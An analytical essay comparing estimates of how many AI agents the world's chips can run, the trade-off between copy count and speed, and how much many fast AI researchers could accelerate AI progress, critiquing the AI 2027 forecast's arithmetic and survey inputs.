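Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It covered Nvidia's Blackwell generation, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with published weights. The answer depended mostly on how much text the model had to take in before it wrote anything:

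| Text in each request | Output from all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Longer requests take more computing power because the model has to process all the earlier text and then read it again for every new token. Coding agents typically work with about 25,000 tokens, and long sessions can run to several hundred thousand. An agent that keeps a whole research project in its context can therefore need 40 times as much computing power per token as a chatbot running on the same model. The formula for reusing a training cluster leaves this out, since it assumes 2*N* operations for every token.

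Epoch AI did not convert these totals into workers, but GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks is a reasonable guide for doing so, because Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Blackwell chips could support 65 to 650 million eight-hour workers at 25,000 tokens per request, or 5 to 54 million at 128,000. Epoch AI expected the token supply for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year.

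*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, reached a much lower total of 6.8 million "digital employees" worldwide in March. It started from 6 million Nvidia H200 chips, which do as much arithmetic as H100s but have more memory, and assigned 60% of them to inference. Eight such chips could produce 3,000 tokens a second, which the post halved to leave room for peaks in demand. At 100 tokens a second per worker, every eight chips could support about 15 workers.

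The blog's total is probably too low. Its chip count is less than a third of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. It also counts only the digital employees who can work at the same time, although each works a 40-hour week and the same chips could run others for the remaining 128 hours. Correcting both could raise the total several times over.

01.me also checked its result against the available electricity. It assumed 650 watts per worker, so the 10 gigawatts it thought available for inference would support about 15 million workers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* instead starts with scenarios for the number of labour-equivalent AI workers and estimates how much energy they would need. At 650 watts each, Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents would take 65 gigawatts, slightly more than Dean projected for all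 the world's AI chips in 2027. To run that many at one company, developers would have to greatly reduce the energy each worker uses.

### Why the counts differ

Some of these counts cover one company and others the whole world, and some assume an eight-hour workday. To remove both differences, the next table shows how many workers one H100e can run at a time, counting three eight-hour workers as one continuous worker. It treats an H200 as one H100e and adds the March 2027 workforce from *AI 2027*, where Dean's budget allocates about 0.42 million H100e to AI researchers.

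| Count | Chips running workers | Workers at one time | Workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues, by thinking speed | 0.48M | 26M | 55 |
| Denain and colleagues, by METR's tasks | 0.48M | 0.8–8M | 2–17 |
| Denain and colleagues, combined | 0.48M | 2.3M | 5 |
| Denain and colleagues, by brain computation | 0.48M | 0.12M | 0.2 |
| Milkweed | 4M | 8M | 2 |
| 01.me | 3.6M | 6.8M | 2 |
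| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 0.42M | 1.5M | 4 |

For the same company, the estimated number of AI workers varies more than 200-fold depending on the measure used. Estimates based on finished work are much closer together, at a few workers per chip. *AI 2027* is in this group, so the conversion behind its 1.5 million coders is not unusually generous. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Milkweed relied on METR's tasks, as did Denain and colleagues, and the *AI 2027* figure is for top coders and a fictional model. Dean also calculated his number of copies differently, from how fast chips can read a model out of memory.

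Reasoning accounts for much of the difference between thinking speed and finished work. When Davidson made his estimate, models mostly answered immediately. Later models write out long chains of reasoning, try things, read the results and try again, which all uses tokens. Token use in 2026 was high even among people whom AI only assisted. By Epoch AI's estimate, Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens each per day, four times what a person thinks in a working day.

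Model size affects how many copies a company can run on a fixed stock of chips, although it cancels out of the training-cluster formula because the cluster grows with the model. A model with twice as many active parameters needs about twice as much arithmetic per token, so the company can run half as many copies. Denain and colleagues could only place GPT-5 between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which makes the number of workers uncertain by a factor of six even if the definition of a worker is settled.

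Working hours make a smaller difference. Steinhardt's 1.8 million years are years of thinking day and night. A person with a 2,000-hour work year works less than a quarter of the hours in a year, so matching that total in 2.4 months would take about 39 million people.

### What counts as one person

In his footnotes, Davidson avoided this problem by defining an expert-level AI as one whose tokens are each worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought, so that ten tokens a second equal one expert. He noted that many weaker AIs might also produce expert work by thinking for longer, but his definition excludes them. The definition is a legitimate way to ask what would happen if such an AI existed. However, it can't tell us how many human experts existing AIs are equivalent to, because their tokens are worth far more than an expert's thought on some tasks and nothing on others.

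The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute, which Denain and colleagues also used, comes from research on inner speech, which found that people think in flashes of words. When the researcher expanded these flashes into full sentences, the rate rose to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt chose the lower number because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen. Using the higher number would divide every count based on thinking speed by 11.

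The exchange rate also changes from task to task. Denain and colleagues noted that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think while translating it. According to 01.me, an agent in March 2026 could produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working without AI, but was no faster, and often slower, at clicking through ordinary office software. The 6.8 million workers in 01.me's estimate could therefore match up to 680 million people at producing code and documents, but at most 6.8 million at using office software. Agents have improved since, but a single number still averages over such differences, and the right average for AI research depends on how researchers divide their time among tasks.

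OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it produces, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI had quadrupled its research staff. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. If an agent runs for a day but needs an hour of a researcher's attention, that hour limits how many agents the researcher can use, however many the chips could support. This may be one reason OpenAI was running only a few agents per researcher when its chips could have run millions of agents.

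A count of copies can also miss improvement. Developers can often get the same performance from a model with less inference compute if they spend more on training it. Epoch AI represented this by making output proportional to

*I* × *T*ᶜ,

where *I* is inference compute, *T* here is training compute, and *c* measures how much inference compute extra training saves. Its earlier research suggested that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A company that doubles both kinds of compute would then get four times the output. If it kept the model the same size and trained it on twice as much data, the number of copies would only double, and each copy would do twice as much work. The trade-off holds over a few orders of magnitude at most, because some tasks are beyond a poorly trained model however long it runs, and extra training eventually stops helping.

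## Trading the number of copies against their speed

Dean's copy counts depend on how the company chooses between many slow copies and far fewer fast ones. He found the range of choices by calculating how quickly chips can read a model out of memory.

### Reading the model for every token

A chip stores a model's weights in memory next to its processor. For each new token, it has to move the weights into the processor again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put the time per token on a single chip at whichever of these is larger:

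*W* / *B* or 2*Nb* / *C*.

The first is the time to read the weights, where *W* is their size in bytes and *B* is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second. The second is the time for the arithmetic, where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of copies the chip serves together and *C* is the chip's speed in FLOP per second. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two.

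A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads about 3.6 terabytes a second, so it needs 4.4 milliseconds to read the model's weights for each token and can produce at most 225 tokens a second for one copy. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip can read the weights once and compute the next token for a whole batch of copies. Up to about 280 copies can share each reading before arithmetic becomes the slower step, and each still gets 225 tokens a second.

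However, each copy needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for all the text the copy has read and written so far. The chip has to read a copy's cache for every token that copy produces, so adding copies gives it more data to read. The caches also eventually fill the chip's memory.

### Spreading a model over several chips

To make each copy faster, a company can divide the weights among several chips, which read their parts at the same time. But a model computes in layers, and the chips have to combine their results several times in each layer before any of them can go on. Erdil's simple model of this, for *n* chips, is

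time per token = 8*Lh*(√*n* − 1) + *W* / (*nB*),

where *L* is the number of layers and *h* is the time a message takes to pass between two chips, about one microsecond on Nvidia hardware. The factor of 8 comes from four exchanges per layer, each of which sends messages around the group twice. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower, however much the company is willing to spend.

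For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 reached about 150. Erdil also found that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of a model's size, a relationship that closely matched Google's measurements of its PaLM models. By that rule, H100s could run a 10-trillion-parameter model of the same kind at only about 20 tokens a second. The projections in *AI 2027* require hundreds of tokens a second, so they depend on better hardware.

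### A worked example with 1,000 chips

Dean assumed that by 2027 the leading company would have its own chip for running models. The chip would have 60 times the silicon area of an H100, 100 times the arithmetic speed and 200 times the memory bandwidth, or 720 TB a second. It would have 17.8 TB of memory and cost $600,000. He then worked out what 1,000 of these chips could do with a model of 10 trillion parameters.

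At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB. Dean set aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. He assumed that each copy works with 20,000 tokens and concluded that 440 copies would fit, at 25 GB each. With the 250 layers and the layer width he assumed, a standard cache would be ten times as large, so his figure implies a compressed one. That is reasonable, because developers already use designs that shrink the cache at least tenfold. But even with compression, a copy that works with 200,000 tokens would need ten times the space, and only 44 would fit.

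For the slow setting, Dean put one complete model on each chip. To generate one token for each of its 440 copies, a chip must read 5 TB of weights and 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB a second, it can do this 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

For the fast setting, he spread each model over a set of 10 chips and ran only 10 copies on each set. The 10 chips together read 7,200 TB a second, and each round requires reading about 5.3 TB. This gives 1,000 copies, each running at 1,350 tokens a second.

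The totals are very different:

440,000 × 45 = 19.8 million tokens a second

1,000 × 1,350 = 1.35 million tokens a second.

The fast copies are 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but together they produce only about one fifteenth as many tokens. In the slow setting, 440 copies share each reading of the weights, so each token requires reading 36 gigabytes. In the fast setting, only 10 copies share it, so each token requires reading about 530 gigabytes.

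Dean assumed that the links between chips would cause no delay. The next table adds two intermediate settings, calculated from his inputs, and shows how Erdil's one-microsecond delay would change each speed. It treats each of Dean's large chips as a single chip with no internal delays, which is a generous assumption.

| Copies on 1,000 chips | Chips per model | Tokens a second each, no delay | With delay |
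|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 200 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 960 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,350 | 200 |

Without delays, the most extreme setting sacrifices many copies for little extra speed. A company could run ten times as many copies by giving up less than a third of the speed. With delays, that setting is hardly possible, because cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 less than doubles their speed. Dean wrote that he had not fully considered communication between chips but was fairly confident that it would not change his curves much. Erdil's formula suggests that it would change them a lot at the fast end, unless the company's chips have much quicker links than Nvidia's or its models need fewer exchanges.

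### The projected path through 2027

Dean guessed that the company would value numbers and speed about equally, so he placed it between the extremes. The table below shows his projection for each quarter, with speeds also given as multiples of the human rate of 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second. The last column compares the arithmetic needed to run the copies with the most the assigned chips could do at 8 bits per parameter, the precision given in Dean's table.

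| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second each | Multiple of human thinking speed | Model size (parameters) | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 10 trillion | 170% |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 22 | 10 trillion | 190% |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 27 | 5 trillion | 110% |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 2 trillion | 50% |

A chip cannot do more than 100% of its peak arithmetic. Dean's method considers only memory, but arithmetic would be the tighter limit in the first three quarters. His worked example uses 4 bits, which doubles the arithmetic a chip can do, but the copies would still need 86% and 97% of the peak in the first two quarters. Denain and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak. Using 8 bits instead of 4 would also double the size of the weights and caches, so each chip would have room for 120 copies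 instead of 440.

The projection makes more sense if the model is sparse, meaning that each token uses only a small part of the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token (*DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*). A sparse model needs little arithmetic, but the copies in a large batch use different parts of it, so the chip still has to read nearly all the weights. Dean's memory calculation would then be about right, but he described the 10 trillion parameters as active, meaning that every token uses them all.

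The last rows also depend on the model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while it improves from the level of a median human researcher to superintelligence. Dean expected AI researchers to achieve this through better algorithms and distillation, in which developers train a small model to reproduce a larger one's abilities. The number of copies late in the year is therefore partly a result of the takeoff it is supposed to help explain. However, the shrinkage has a limited effect on Dean's projection. Total output grows 3.7-fold over the year, and the chips assigned to AI researchers grow 2.5-fold, so the smaller model accounts for only a 1.5-fold gain.

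### Differences between the story and its supplement

The story itself has fewer and faster copies than Dean's table:

| Month of 2027 | Copies in *AI 2027* | Speed | Workforce described |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 of Agent-3 | 30 times human thinking speed | 50,000 of the best human coder, each 30 times as fast |
| June | 250,000 of Agent-3 | not stated | a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
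| September | 300,000 of Agent-4 | about 50 times human thinking speed | each copy better than any human at AI research |

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed makes the two documents comparable. The story's March workforce does as much thinking as 6 million people at normal speed, and Dean's first-quarter workforce does as much as 5.2 million. For September the figures are 15 million and 13.5 million. The totals are close, so the documents differ mostly in how they trade copies against speed. Running copies faster should reduce the total number of tokens they produce, but the story's faster copies produce slightly more than Dean's.

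The summary of Dean's supplement is harder to reconcile with the rest. It projects that by the end of 2027 the company will run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, on the same 6% of its computing power. That equals 50 million people thinking at normal speed, whereas the 600,000 copies in his table equal 19 million. The summary refers to major gains in algorithmic efficiency by then, but the table already includes the smaller model. The table's figure is the better one to use because Dean gave its inputs.

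### Serving speeds in 2026

Ordinary AI services in 2026 ran well below these speeds. Opus 4.6 produced about 40 tokens a second in Anthropic's coding tool, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please*, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* listed 52.8 for its successor, Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* listed 55 to 69 for a stronger Anthropic model released in September, depending on how much effort the user requested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 78. These speeds are all three to six times human thinking speed.

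Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. On a fixed budget, a customer could buy half as many tokens and, at the full 2.5 times speed, run a fifth as many copies at a time. The price may overstate what the speed costs Anthropic, since SemiAnalysis believed the fast version of Opus 4.6 was the company's most profitable product. That version also slowed after its launch, from over 100 tokens a second to about 70.

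Specialised chips produced much larger speedups. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. That is 56 times human thinking speed, above the 50 times that *AI 2027* projects for September 2027, a year later. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) had reported that a smaller model exceeded 1,000 tokens a second. Both models ran on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer.

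These chips are fast because they use a kind of memory built into the processor. By Dean's figures, one Cerebras chip has 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but holds only 44 gigabytes. A 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would fill 114 of these chips, which would cost $230 million to $340 million, before any copy had a cache. One of Dean's $600,000 chips would hold the same model and 440 caches. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be far smaller. Capacity was still scarce, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* reported that only a small group of customers had access at first. The speeds in *AI 2027* were clearly achievable by late 2026, but nobody had shown that a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model at those speeds.

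### Thinking speed and task speed

A copy's task speed depends only partly on its thinking speed. If a person needs time *H* for a task, the copy's task speed is

*H* / (*n*/*v* + *w*),

where *n* is the number of tokens the copy writes one after another, including those it spends on mistakes, *v* is its speed in tokens a second, and *w* is the time it waits for tools, tests or other people.

Suppose a programming task takes a person an hour. A copy running at 400 tokens a second, 30 times human thinking speed, writes 100,000 tokens and waits two minutes for tests to run. It finishes in just over six minutes, so its task speed is about 10 times the person's. Doubling its thinking speed raises its task speed only to about 15 times. Even an infinitely fast copy could not exceed 30 times, because the tests would still take two minutes.

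Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superhuman coder's 30-fold speed as task speed, but the story's arithmetic is looser. In *Footnotes*, they explain that the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 run at 30 times human thinking speed, and that each superhuman coder uses about four copies on average. Dividing by four gives the 50,000 coders, who work 30 times as fast as the best human. This calculation assumes that task speed equals thinking speed.

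GPT-5's token use gives a rough check on the assumption. Four copies have two minutes to do an hour of a top coder's work. At 400 tokens a second each, they can write 192,000 tokens in that time, which is near the low end of what GPT-5 used on METR's hour-long tasks. Agent-3 would need to use about as few tokens while doing harder work, dividing it evenly among the four copies and hardly ever waiting. That is possible for a much better model, but the factor of four is a guess, and a factor of 20 would leave 10,000 coders.

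The time a model takes on a task can depend more on how many tokens it writes than on how fast it writes them. Artificial Analysis calculates how long models spend generating text for each task in its test suite by dividing the tokens they write by their speed. On its *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort took 41.5 minutes per task and had the top score, 65. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, took 51.4 minutes and scored 27. These times exclude any waiting for tools, so finishing the tasks could take longer.

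A company can also speed up a task by putting more copies on it, if the work divides into parts. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of other agents on one project, and sometimes more than a thousand. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 decides how much computing power each task deserves. On the most important tasks it thinks for longer, makes several attempts and keeps the best, or starts more copies of itself. The average of four copies per coder could therefore include a wide range, with a few urgent projects using thousands of copies and routine work using one.

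## How much faster research goes with many fast copies

In *AI 2027*, labour equal to 1.5 million top coders gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of only 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier for a superhuman coder at 5. They guessed that superhuman coders would do the coding about 100 times as fast. But experiments would still take time on a fixed stock of chips, and humans would still choose which experiments to run and interpret the results.

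If coding takes a share *f* of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/100).

If coding takes up half of a project's time, almost unlimited coding labour makes the project go about twice as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, coding would have to take up 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore based their estimate on how a company with that much labour could learn more from the same chips, rather than on the hours saved.

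### The superhuman coder's multiplier

They listed four ways to do that and one disadvantage, and guessed a range for each:

| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
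| Blind spots that all the coders share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The gain from concentrating chips is the largest. Suppose a company gives its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth of them. With human coders, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips are mostly idle while it writes the next program. With superhuman coders, it can start the next experiment almost as soon as the last one ends, so it goes nearly five times as fast. The gain for the whole company is smaller because the other teams have to wait. To waste less computing power, the coders would check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it run and stop it once the outcome is clear. At the time of the forecast, even leading companies often ran medium-sized experiments overnight with nobody watching.

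The geometric midpoints of the five ranges multiply to 5.85. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The list leaves out that superhuman coders would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier. But the same method gives an implausibly high result for more advanced AI, which suggests that it overestimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland weighed both points and settled on 5.

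All five ranges are guesses. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, described part of the reasoning as "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities". The gains probably also overlap, since a company that stops failing experiments early saves less by making them smaller. In a set of interviews, AI researchers estimated such gains one at a time, and their estimates multiplied to about 14 on average, but their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5. Part of the difference is that the direct estimates covered all AI progress, including the contribution of new chips. A fivefold speed-up overall corresponds to about ninefold for software. If the estimates in Kokotajlo and Lifland's list are too high to a similar degree, the superhuman coder's multiplier would be between 2 and 4.

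### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also chooses the experiments, which weakens a common objection to large multipliers. The objection is that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles progress even if every step takes as long as before. Their reply is sound if much better experiments exist and the AI can recognise them in advance.

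Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways. The first extends the list of gains they used for the superhuman coder. It takes the coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplies it by gains from prioritising projects, catching faulty designs and shrinking experiments, each between 1.5 and 3. Having many researchers think about every choice would add a factor of 2 to 8, and better individual judgement a factor of 1.5 to 5. Shared blind spots would multiply the result by 0.3 to 1. This gives a multiplier of 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. They thought this too high and gave more weight to the other two estimates, 26 and 24. For the superhuman coder, they had only the estimate from the list.

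The estimates of 26 and 24 are based on four small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland collected the first three in the table below, and the fourth, a set of interviews, comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

| Survey | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 185 people | With 10 times the compute, research would go 1.2 to 2 times as fast (median) |
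| Slack poll | 6 AI safety researchers | With 10 times the compute, 1.18 times as fast; with a tenth, 0.6 times as fast (medians) |
| Survey of friends, 2024–25 | 8 current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff | If everyone were as good as the company's best instead of its median, 6.25 times as fast (median) |
| Interviews, March 2024 | 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies | With 30 copies of everyone, each 30 times as fast, AI progress would go 1.5 to 20 times as fast |

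The estimate of 26 is a chain of four steps:

7 (speed) × 3 (numbers) × 2.5 (talent) × about 0.5 (sameness) ≈ 26.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast with the same chips, so each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of working time. Based on the polls, they judged that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their usual pace. They extrapolated this to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute, so research would go roughly 7 times as fast (30 × 22%).

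That extrapolation contains a small arithmetic error. The formula in their footnote assumes constant elasticity, meaning that every tenfold cut in compute reduces the pace by the same proportion. It gives

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.26,

so the pace would be 26% of normal and the first step 7.7. The final estimate would rise from 26 to about 29. But constant elasticity may itself be too optimistic. In the Slack poll, losing nine tenths of their compute slowed researchers down much more than having ten times as much sped them up. If compute matters more the scarcer it is, the pace at a thirtieth would be below 26%, and the printed 22% may be closer to the truth.

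The 40% matters more. The Slack poll's median was 60%, which by the same formula would make the first step 14 and the SAR's multiplier about 52. The lowest answer, 20%, would make the first step 2.8 and the multiplier about 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 40% because the respondents' work needed less compute than research on the largest models. The adjustment is reasonable, but they had to guess its size. Lifland also thought the first step should be about 10, because AI researchers don't need to sleep, while Kokotajlo preferred to keep 7.

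For the second step, Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what 30 times as many researchers could do and guessed that they would speed up research by a factor of 3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. The extra researchers could watch experiments as they run, put more thought into each design and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. The 2.5 for talent is the square root of the 6.25 in the survey of friends, because they assumed that companies today are halfway between an all-median and an all-best staff. Finally, the AI researchers would mostly be copies of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.28 and 0.95, though their table gives 0.25 as the lower end.

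The estimate of 24 starts from the interview answers, which average about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the interviewees imagined copies of ordinary colleagues rather than of the best researcher. This gives 25, and their simulation gave 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

Kokotajlo and Lifland called the agreement between 26 and 24 surprising, and chose 25. But for the situation the interviewees considered, 30 copies of everyone at 30 times the speed, the chain gives 7 × 3 = 21, while the interviews give about 10. The final results are close because Kokotajlo and Lifland halved the chain's result for sameness but not the interviews'. With the same discount, the interviews would give about 12. Both calculations also include the 2.5 for talent, so an error in it would shift both results in the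 same direction.

### How much weight the surveys bear

The interviews are the best of this evidence, since they asked people who had worked at leading AI companies about almost exactly the right scenario. The interviewer told them that the copies would have their own chips, so that running them took nothing from experiments. Each researcher then estimated how quickly AI would make a given number of years of normal progress. The table converts their answers into speed-ups:

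| Researcher | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years | 30 or 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 to 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times | – |
| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times | – |

The geometric mean of the researchers' answers for the shortest period is a fivefold speed-up, or 3.5-fold without Researcher 3. The average also depends on the period, because Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up for the first three years of progress but only about threefold for ten years.

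Most interviewees said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for chips. They agreed much less about how far AI labour could get around this. Their estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to a factor of 100. Some thought better experiment design could help enormously, but one thought even near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another doubted that small experiments could replace large ones, because some techniques work only in large models. Forethought found the interviewees through professional contacts and thought they best represented researchers who expect fast progress.

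The estimates of 26 and 24 therefore depend on at most 19 people, many of them friends or contacts of the forecasters, imagining a situation none of them had experienced. The Twitter poll is larger, but it asked about having more compute, whereas the SAR would have too little. The answers support the view that experiments would hold research back severely, since in them 900 times as much labour never produced more than a 20-fold speed-up. But they cannot show whether the SAR's multiplier would be 10 or 50, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's wide published ranges reflect this.

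In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts with experience in AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting general events. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If software accounts for half of progress and chips arrive at the usual rate, this threefold acceleration requires a software multiplier of 5 for two years, which is also the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the superhuman coder.

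These probabilities also reflect the chance that AI able to automate research would not arrive in time, so the conditional answers are a better guide to the multiplier itself. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The sample was small, and some participants seem to have misunderstood the definition of acceleration. Still, many informed people doubted that even very capable AI researchers would produce a multiplier of 5 within a few years.

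### Speed and head count

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's chain, extra speed raises progress more than extra people do. Making everyone 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 7, but employing 30 times as many people multiplies it by only 3. If each further 30-fold increase in staff tripled progress again, 900 times as many people at normal speed would raise it ninefold. The same amount of labour from 30 times as many people working 30 times as fast raises it 21-fold. A total such as "1.5 million coders" combines numbers and speed, so it doesn't show this difference.

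Speeding up researchers helps more than adding researchers because research happens in rounds. A researcher tests an idea, learns from the result and then has a better idea. A faster researcher completes more rounds in a month, while extra colleagues mostly increase how much gets done in each round. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. Trammell argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers productively at any moment. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise that number, but developing those tools also takes research.

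The time experiments take also limits what speed can achieve. The chain treats a researcher who works 30 times as fast like one who has a thirtieth of the chips. But the researcher with fewer chips can still get the result of a small experiment in an hour, which would feel like 30 hours to the fast researcher. The poll question about having less compute doesn't capture this longer wait, so the factor of 7 may be too high.

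### Teams of agents

Economists call the diminishing returns from adding researchers the "stepping on toes effect", a term that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also uses. One interviewee expected AI researchers to have the same problem, because they might have to review each other's code. By late 2026, several groups had tested the effect with real agents.

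Agent teams usually do better than single agents, but not in proportion to their size. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, and that larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent by 21% on a programming contest problem. On the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model, the four agents did no better than one.

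*AgentRxiv* (2025) found that three automated laboratories working in parallel reached accuracy milestones sooner than one, but they duplicated some work and cost $280 instead of $92. Results like this roughly fit Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3, which implies that each doubling of the workforce adds only about 25% to progress. However, the tests cover far smaller teams and shorter projects than those in *AI 2027*, so they cannot confirm the figure.

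Good organisation can recover part of the loss. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had specialised roles and shared their results wrote graphics-chip code that ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from agents working independently. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that many small teams did better than one large team on the same budget. In a large team, agents tend to go along with the majority and settle on a compromise worse than the best member's answer.

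*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for choosing between more agents and more time. A team of *N* agents working for time *t* gets the score

100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* × log(*γt* + 1) × log(*βN* + 1)

and *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants. Once the team is large, each doubling of *N* adds the same fixed amount to the last factor, so going from 50 to 100 agents helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. Extra agents also add less to the score when *t* is already very long. The formula is useful for planning, but it is weak evidence of diminishing returns, since its designers chose a form that has them.

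Much larger groups have also produced results. According to *Avalon-M1*, about ten thousand agents working at the same time produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the number of agents contributed. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes ten thousand AI researchers whose single goal is to improve how language models are trained, and who compete for computing power by applying for grants. One lab in this society reported a method that needs about 30% less compute for the same quality, but the labs that tested it disagree about whether it works.

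### Identical copies

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they will probably overlook the same mistakes. Human researchers bring different training and habits of thought to a problem. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr, who disagreed about it for decades.

One reply is to imagine a company that can copy its best engineer. The copies start with no new ideas or background, but they can study different subjects and develop new ideas as they work. The company's alternative is to hire from a limited pool, and each new hire is likely to be less able than the last. On this view, an extra copy of an excellent researcher is worth at least as much as an extra human.

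The reply is convincing for the first few duplicates. It is weaker for a company made up entirely of them, because nobody would be left to notice the mistakes they all make. Discussion among existing models also reduces the variety of their ideas. Trammell accepts that AI teams are now much less diverse than human ones and calls this a severe limitation. But he expects developers will eventually be able to train copies to differ from one another more than people do.

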